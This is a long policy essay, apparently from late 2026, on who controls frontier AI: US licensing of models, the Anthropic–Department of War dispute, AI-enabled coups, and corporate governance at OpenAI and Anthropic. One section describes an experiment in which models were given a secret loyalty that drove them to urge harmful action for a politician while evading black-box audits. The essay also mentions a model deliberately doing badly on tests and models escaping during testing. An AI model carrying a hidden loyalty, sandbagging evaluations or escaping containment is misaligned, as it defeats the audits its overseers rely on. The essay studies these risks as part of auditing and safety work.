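Critics with quite different politics concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a nominally voluntary order had become a mandatory system of prior approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "arbitrary" and suggested that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic.

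Nobody has shown that this was the motive. The release of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against it, because the government soon restricted OpenAI too, despite having no comparable dispute with the company. But the evidence is weak because the government only made a request of OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. All three gaps affect who holds power. If only some developers have seen the rules, they can prepare for them better than their rivals can. If the rules prevent sharing with other governments, the UK AI Security Institute could lose its early access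 to American models, which provides one of the few outside checks that the White House doesn't control.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

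Conner had described the political danger in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. But in either hypothetical case the model could be perfectly safe, and the unfairness would come from the choice of who got it first.

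The events therefore complicate the simplest argument for narrow tests, which is that a safety regulator can avoid affecting the distribution of power. Any decision to release a model in stages gives some people a capability before others. For almost two weeks, about 20 approved partners had a hacking and coding tool that their competitors lacked. A fifth ground about concentration of power would not have corrected this, because the officials applying it would also have been granting the access.

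A better remedy would constrain the officials. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He wants these limits to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. This would close a serious gap in Anthropic's proposal, whose safeguards bind only the agency that would enforce the new law. Those safeguards would not cover the Commerce Department's export controls or the Defense Department's power over suppliers, which it had already used against Anthropic.

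### "All lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still barred the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

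Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion for the following events. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Supply-chain law lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way. Instead, the department used a rarely invoked procurement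 law from 2018.

The government did much more than replace one supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

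### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and Parloff explains that Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

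In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin set aside the designation before her. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim". Anthropic had argued in that case that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department of War in its own case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk under the 2018 law. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology, and found that he had not exceeded his powers under the statute or the Constitution.

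The judges had indicated how they would rule when they heard the case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

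The two rulings concern different laws and somewhat different conduct, so they can both stand. A judge could think that the military may stop using a supplier it distrusts but that the president may not punish the supplier for saying no. However, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the appeals ruling widened what could count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. That seems right, because every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable and the worries that Katsas and Rao expressed about Claude could therefore apply to nearly any developer.

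On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it probably would. He noted that in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

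### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government fears that a private company could decide how the military fights. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't supply a tool that the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of it. His reasons are that a commander needs to know the tool will work, and that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

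Anthropic fears that "lawful" covers too much. The clearest example, from Amodei's essay, is that agencies can now legally buy Americans' data in bulk, and a capable model could turn that data into a detailed picture of almost anyone. The remedies he proposes for state power largely overlap with the two prohibitions in the contract, through which Anthropic was seeking limits that Congress had not enacted.

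The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, NTD reported, but Metz says that the government rejected any restrictions. Both sides therefore cared less about the military's current plans than about who would make later decisions. A safety test could have settled very little of this dispute over institutional control. An evaluator could have measured how predictably Claude followed orders, which might have reassured Katsas, but no test could determine whether Anthropic or the government should have final authority over a lawful order.

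The government has the better argument about who should make military policy, but that argument supports buying AI from another company, not stopping an arms manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. The broader ban also matters for the design of safety certification. It relied on the phrase "supply chain risk", which officials could interpret to cover a disagreement over contract terms, and they could probably interpret "concentration of power" even more broadly.

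Contracts are also a poor long-term check on the state because a rival can accept the terms that one developer refuses. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work soon after Anthropic's negotiations failed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a legislative check. The Senate already confirms the most senior officials, which is usually enough for human staff because one bad employee can do only limited harm. A single AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so the paper suggests requiring Senate consent before the government deploys one on that scale.

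## Checking whom an AI model serves

Before the Senate could sensibly consent to an AI system that does the work of a whole bureaucracy, senators would need to know whom the system obeys, because it might put one person's interests ahead of everyone else's.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers. The AI would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which no system did in April 2025. AI has since come much closer in hacking at least, judging by the thousands of vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found a year later.

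### Coups without accomplices

Nobody has been able to seize a country alone, because even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought thinks this helps explain why mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

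The need for helpers also weakens rulers who already hold power. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that a dictator's subordinates shirk, steal, leak and conspire. The most capable are the most dangerous, because a general who can win a war can also stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to pick loyal but mediocre subordinates, and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let a dictator watch his subordinates more closely, for instance with a system that flags changes in a local official's spending or meetings, or replace them altogether.

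Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make human cooperation unnecessary.

The most straightforward way AI could enable a coup is through an AI workforce that openly obeys an institution's leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him.

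Someone outside the chain of command could rely on a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve the interests of one person or group against those of whoever it appears to serve. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. A plotter normally has to win over officers one by one, and any of them might report him. He would not have to persuade anyone if the army had unknowingly deployed thousands of AI systems already loyal to him. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

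A small group might also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, which is close to what Cotra fears from a company that pulls ahead. This route doesn't require anyone to deploy AI in the army or the government first. A conspiracy to build weapons or break into military networks normally needs engineers and hackers, any of whom could blow the whistle. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. A leader who alone could direct them would have the expertise he needed without involving people who might expose him. He might get that access gradually, by asking for an unrestricted version to make himself more productive while the company restricted everyone else for safety reasons.

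The three dangers reinforce one another. An executive with AI engineers that obeyed only him could tamper with a later model without help from human engineers. If he also had the best AI, outsiders might lack the tools to detect the tampering.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare such coups with the more familiar fear that AI itself will take over. In both cases superhuman AI seizes power, but in a takeover the AI is misaligned and acts for itself, while in a coup it acts for the small group that controls it. They consider the two risks about equally important, but think coups have had much less attention.

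An AI's misalignment would not reliably prevent a coup, because the plotter might not know about it. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed until the AI took power from the plotter. Gunitsky opens with a similar story by Stanisław Lem, in which a paranoid robot king kills his court and has himself extended into every corner of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to plot against him.

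### What an auditor would have to examine

Of the three dangers, secret loyalty most resembles a hidden defect in a product, so it is the most natural subject for an audit. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data, and the code that ran the training. It also wants developers to have several independent groups test their models adversarially, and to maintain security controls that even the company's senior executives cannot bypass. That last demand is unusual, because most security departments protect a company's leaders from outsiders.

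Each kind of access makes up for a weakness in the others. Someone who can only talk to the model has to guess which prompts would reveal a loyalty. Someone with the training data can look for suspicious examples instead, but has to trust that the developer handed over all the data. The code and access records help show whether it did. Evaluators embedded in a company, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, have the best chance of getting all of this access.

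Forethought gives several reasons why auditors might fail. Their own AI may be weaker than the developer's, so they may not understand what they are inspecting. A loyal model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Even if an army inspects a system carefully before buying it, the AI that helped build the system could already have been compromised for years. Forethought therefore wants auditors to start with the models that developers use internally, long before the military is involved.

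Forethought expects the tools for detecting secret loyalties to improve as well. It also notes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work took so much technical labour.

### An experiment with a known loyalty

Until recently nobody had tested auditing methods on a model with this kind of loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested them on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each was loyal to one real politician. The models behaved normally in nearly all conversations, but in one narrow circumstance they encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf. They did this in about 70% of the conversations where that circumstance arose, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about someone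 else.

The audits were "black-box", meaning that the auditor could give the model text and read its replies but could not look inside it. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer
- writing the beginning of its private notes
- having it continue a text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

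The experiment varied how much the auditor knew in advance. Each method had ten prompts, each used three times, which gave 30 responses for every combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When the loyalty takes effect, but not whom it serves | 0% |
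| Whom it serves, but not when it takes effect | 0 to 17%, depending on method and model |

Zero out of 30 responses is weak evidence by itself, because the true rate could still be as high as 10% by a common rule of thumb (3/*n* when something happens in none of *n* tries). But the first three rows of the table cover 1,350 responses across five methods and three models, and none revealed the loyalty. The auditor had to know whom to suspect, and knowing when the loyalty took effect didn't help.

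The 17% came from asking the middle-sized model directly, and the same method produced 10% with the other two. These are rates per response, and an auditor can ask more than once. Five revealing answers out of 30 would alarm most auditors, particularly since the original models, without the loyalty, gave none. But Lamerton and Roger checked the answers by hand and knew exactly what they were looking for. In three other models, where examples of the loyalty made up a much smaller share of the training data, no method revealed it in more than one response out of 30.

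They also tried Petri, an AI agent that conducts whole conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. Across 20 conversations at each level of knowledge, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from the original ones in any of the situations in the table. When Petri was told both whom the loyalty served and when it took effect, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest original model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations because it was easy to lead astray, even though it had not been made loyal to anyone.

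A careful auditor therefore needs to compare the suspected beneficiary with other people. Lamerton and Roger repeated the five fixed methods on the middle-sized model, still giving the auditor a suspect and the circumstance, but replaced the real beneficiary with four other politicians. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8% for the others. So an auditor with the right suspect and circumstance can confirm a loyalty fairly well.

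An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the circumstances has to try every combination, which takes much more testing. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, a person or an automated system would have to judge 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely beneficiaries. For a leading developer, that list might be short, with the chief executive, the largest shareholders and a few officials near the top. The list of circumstances is harder to shorten.

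### Reading the training data

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 conversations from the data and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They then looked at those rated 5.

| Share of the data that carried the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, how many carried the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
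| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, a third of the flagged conversations carried the loyalty, compared with about 3% of the whole set, so the monitor did far better than chance. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single true example is enough to start an investigation, which seems right for a small dataset. But in every sample the monitor also gave its top rating to two innocent conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. A human reviewer might still notice that many of the flagged conversations favoured the same person, but this would take a lot of work, and 15 flagged conversations are too few to show how well the method would do at that scale.

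Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such monitoring. They did not try white-box methods, in which an auditor examines the model's internal workings, but consider them promising. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected hidden triggers in other deceptive models with fairly simple measurements of internal activity, and Marks and colleagues, who used white-box methods to recover a hidden objective that direct questions had not revealed. Nobody yet knows whether these methods would work against a developer that had set out to defeat them.

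The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on conversation alone, but much weaker evidence against auditing in general. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters and one narrow loyalty, which often failed to appear outside conversations like those in the main test. A loyalty that worked in more situations might be more dangerous but also easier to find, because an auditor would be more likely to come across it by accident.

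### What a clean audit leaves open

If a secretly loyal model looks the same as an ordinary one to auditors who don't know whom to suspect, a clean result from them is no evidence that the model has no secret loyalty. Before relying on a certificate that says "no secret loyalty found", a buyer would need to know how often the same audit finds loyalties that researchers have planted to test it. Auditors could publish that rate, as makers of medical tests publish how many infections their tests miss. The rate would still only cover the kinds of loyalty that the researchers had thought of.

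A perfect audit would also miss the other two dangers. A model that openly puts a president's orders above the law has no secret loyalty, so it would pass. So would an honest model that only one executive may use. To find these problems, an auditor would have to read the instructions that set the system's priorities, see who has accounts for the unrestricted version, and check how the company divides its computing power. Forethought asks developers to share this kind of information, including what their models can do and how the developers use their computing power. Most of this information is ordinary record-keeping, and an accountant could check much of it.

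Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities, so that no small group has an advantage. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* agrees that this creates checks and balances, but warns that spreading powerful AI widely has its own risks. A safety tester who sees a model with dangerous hacking skills will usually want fewer people to have it. Both concerns are reasonable, and one compromise is to give access to a few groups that don't answer to one another, such as the technical staffs of the legislature and the executive.

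### Teaching a model to refuse

Another approach is to train the model itself to refuse to help plotters. Forethought suggests that developers write this into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Anthropic has done so in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants, but it sets a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

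Its reasoning about power is very close to Forethought's. People who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that check by making those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. One of the absolute prohibitions is on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

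In less flagrant cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate. The constitution offers three main tests:

- Process: does the person gain power by means that people widely accept as fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, or by fraud, coercion or getting round legal limits?
- Accountability: can courts, voters, the press or other institutions still check the power?
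- Transparency: does the person act openly, or depend on concealment?

These questions are sensible and cover some problems that antitrust law misses. The company in Cotra's scenario would pass the test of process, since it built a better product, but it could fail on accountability once governments depended on it for their defence. The tests are hardest to apply when they matter most, as in a disputed election, when both candidates will say that the process was fair and that they are defending the constitution. Forethought asks what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what the law is, or when it knows too little to judge, and admits that the right behaviour may be hard to specify without making the system less useful for everything else.

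An evaluator could check whether a model follows such rules by changing one detail of a request at a time. For example, the evaluator could ask for a plan to delay an election on behalf of a president who has lost in court, then ask for the same plan on behalf of one who has won. The evaluator could also send the same request first as a stranger and then as Anthropic's chief executive. If the model helped only the chief executive, that would be worrying even if it did nothing secretly. The evaluator should also split the plan into small requests, because few plotters would ask explicitly for a coup, and a request such as drawing up a duty roster for the palace guard looks innocent by itself.

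A good score would apply only to the version the evaluator tested. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and specialised ones may follow different rules. Forethought notes that developers' employees often have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. An insider plotting to seize power would prefer one of those, so an evaluator would need to know which versions exist and who can use them.

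### When the developer can change the rules

Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it, so the protection it offers against Anthropic's leaders depends partly on those leaders. Claude isn't supposed to prevent such a change, because the constitution generally puts safety first, which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in a seizure of power, but it shouldn't sabotage its own retraining to preserve that refusal. This restriction is reasonable while developers can't be sure that a model's values are sound.

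Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but argues that a leader can't remove all of them alone. A company's leader can't remove government oversight, and a customer plotting to seize power can't remove terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. Forethought also argues that other safeguards become harder to drop once people have accepted the reasons for them and found them not very burdensome. It adds that many leaders would think of seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so rules that prevent the opportunity may never face a determined attempt to defeat them.

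The timing of the rules also matters. Today no executive can be sure that he, rather than a rival or a president, would end up in control. That gives even ambitious people a reason to accept limits that bind everyone, and they can then watch one another. This reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

Perhaps the best reply is that changing a published rule takes people and leaves evidence. Forethought wants the AI systems that do a developer's research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties or bypass security. If they did refuse, an executive who wanted a model loyal to him would first have to change the research systems. He would need human engineers for that, and any of them could object or go to the press, so the rule would restore some of the need for accomplices that AI had removed. This works much better against a secret plan than against an open one. If the board formally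 removed the clause about power, the engineers might complain but still make the change.

Customers can also press for weaker rules. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" concerned a contract rather than Claude's training, but a government that objects to a contract ruling out some uses will probably also object to a model that refuses them. Forethought expects military leaders to distrust systems that decide for themselves which orders are legal. This is understandable, because a robot that wrongly refuses a lawful order in a war could get people killed. But robots must be able to refuse some orders if they are to protect against a coup.

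### The odds of control by a few people

Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration* in November 2026, and the essay also appeared on LessWrong under the username nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that, or roughly a third.

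Both figures assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that people find a reliable way to align it. If the chance that both happen is 60%, the chance that both happen and a small group takes control is 0.6 × 23%, or about 14%. The total chance of a small group taking control could be somewhat higher, because it might also do so with less advanced AI or with AI that later turned against it.

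The estimates combine what nonplus calls "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them. Splitting a large question into smaller ones can expose a bad assumption, but it can't supply data about an event that has never happened. The 23% isn't comparable with the 18% chance of catastrophe that experts gave for power centralisation in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, because that survey covered a much broader range of harms and only the next five years. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total.

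More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for less of the risk, mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the government has the means to act, but officials might not see the danger in time. When Forethought wrote in 2025, developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do, and a government relying on a model with a secret loyalty would not know about it. The low estimate for companies, 8%, therefore assumes some of the auditing and disclosure that Forethought recommends, and it might be too low if those failed.

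A government strong enough to stop a company is also strong enough to take it over or become its partner, and its leader may prefer that. Officials who read a developer's secret reports would then be protecting the public from the company while also helping the president see what it could do for him. Several of Forethought's proposals for governments address this risk: legislators should have their own technical experts, armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours would also require several independent people, each of whom could refuse, to authorise any extreme action by a military system.

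## Who controls an AI developer

A developer can train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power, but whoever runs the developer may be able to undo that training. Other people therefore need the authority to overrule or dismiss that person. Amodei has called for more separation of power inside AI companies than most businesses have, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to create some. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

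### OpenAI's promise about power

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests. That person can usually enforce it in court, but humanity can't easily do so.

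The promise concerns what people do with OpenAI's technology, so it doesn't seem to cover OpenAI's own market share or lobbying. The charter also doesn't explain what "unduly" means. Another promise in the charter could increase concentration. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would make a reckless race less likely but leave one fewer competitor.

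### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board had authority over all of OpenAI, including its business. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days after his dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

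An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how the board would have handled a dangerous model. It was still a good test of formal authority. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but they couldn't run an AI company without engineers or money, and the people who supplied these decided the outcome although they had no vote. One could also count the revolt as a check that worked, because the board never gave the staff a convincing reason for the dismissal.

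### What OpenAI agreed with two states

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity but controls the company through a special class of shares.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these:

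- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits or any other interest.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
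- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

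Delaware's conditions are similar. They include advance notice of significant governance changes and the two directors who serve only the Foundation, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The mission-only rule is the most valuable condition, because directors of an ordinary company would have to consider the revenue lost by holding back a model. But OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. The rule may not cover concentration of power either. If a government wanted exclusive use of a model, the directors could treat the request as an ordinary commercial contract and consider profit. The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, also doesn't mention safety.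 One critic, Ebrahim, told Fortune in February 2026 that this omission would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

The Foundation can also give up its special shares if its board decides to. The attorney general would probably get three weeks' notice, but he has no veto and would have to persuade a court in San Francisco. He might be reluctant to try, because pushing OpenAI too hard could lead it to leave California. The first condition in the memorandum is that OpenAI keeps its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy.

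### Stopping a release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff think that a new model is too dangerous to release, and Altman disagrees. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, so Altman can overrule his staff. The Safety and Security Committee can in turn overrule him. If he released the model anyway, the company's board could dismiss him, and the Foundation's board could replace any company directors who refused to.

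Overlapping membership weakens these checks. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so if Kolter's committee blocked a lucrative release, the nine could probably replace most of its members. The California memorandum requires notice of material changes to the committee's authority but doesn't mention changes to its membership.

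In June 2026 another critic, Fried, told Fortune that the directors were no more constrained than their predecessors had been in 2023. He didn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thought that such a structure has to work for decades, under people who may be less congenial. He cited the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board came into conflict with its parent company.

There is now some evidence that the committee acts. When the restructuring went through, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that it had delayed other models by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. That answers part of Weissman's charge, but outsiders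 don't know which models Kolter meant or how long the delays lasted, and a company can accept a short delay much more easily than a refusal.

The public learned of those delays only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, over its departure from its original structure. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place, but it is not evidence of how well the Foundation oversees the company.

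The Hugging Face incident in July raised a different problem, because the models escaped during testing, before anyone had asked the committee to approve a release. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The committee has authority over how the company develops models, so it could have intervened if it had known. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that it was the company that ensured safety.

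### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company thought this was not enough because the law allows directors to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' returns but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore gave trustees with no financial stake the power to elect some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, and later a majority. They now elect four of the seven directors.

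Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

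Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
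| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust, through one share | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |

The founders keep this control no matter how little of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in total. He also says that a block of 847 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares and that the founders own roughly a tenth of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and still 50.1% of the votes.

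Their special share lapses once the founders' group has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

Anthropic tells investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one group of investors elected one of the seven directors until the sale, but the founders' share now decides all three seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

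It is harder to find out who can change the Trust itself. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. In early October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

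### Stopping a release at Anthropic

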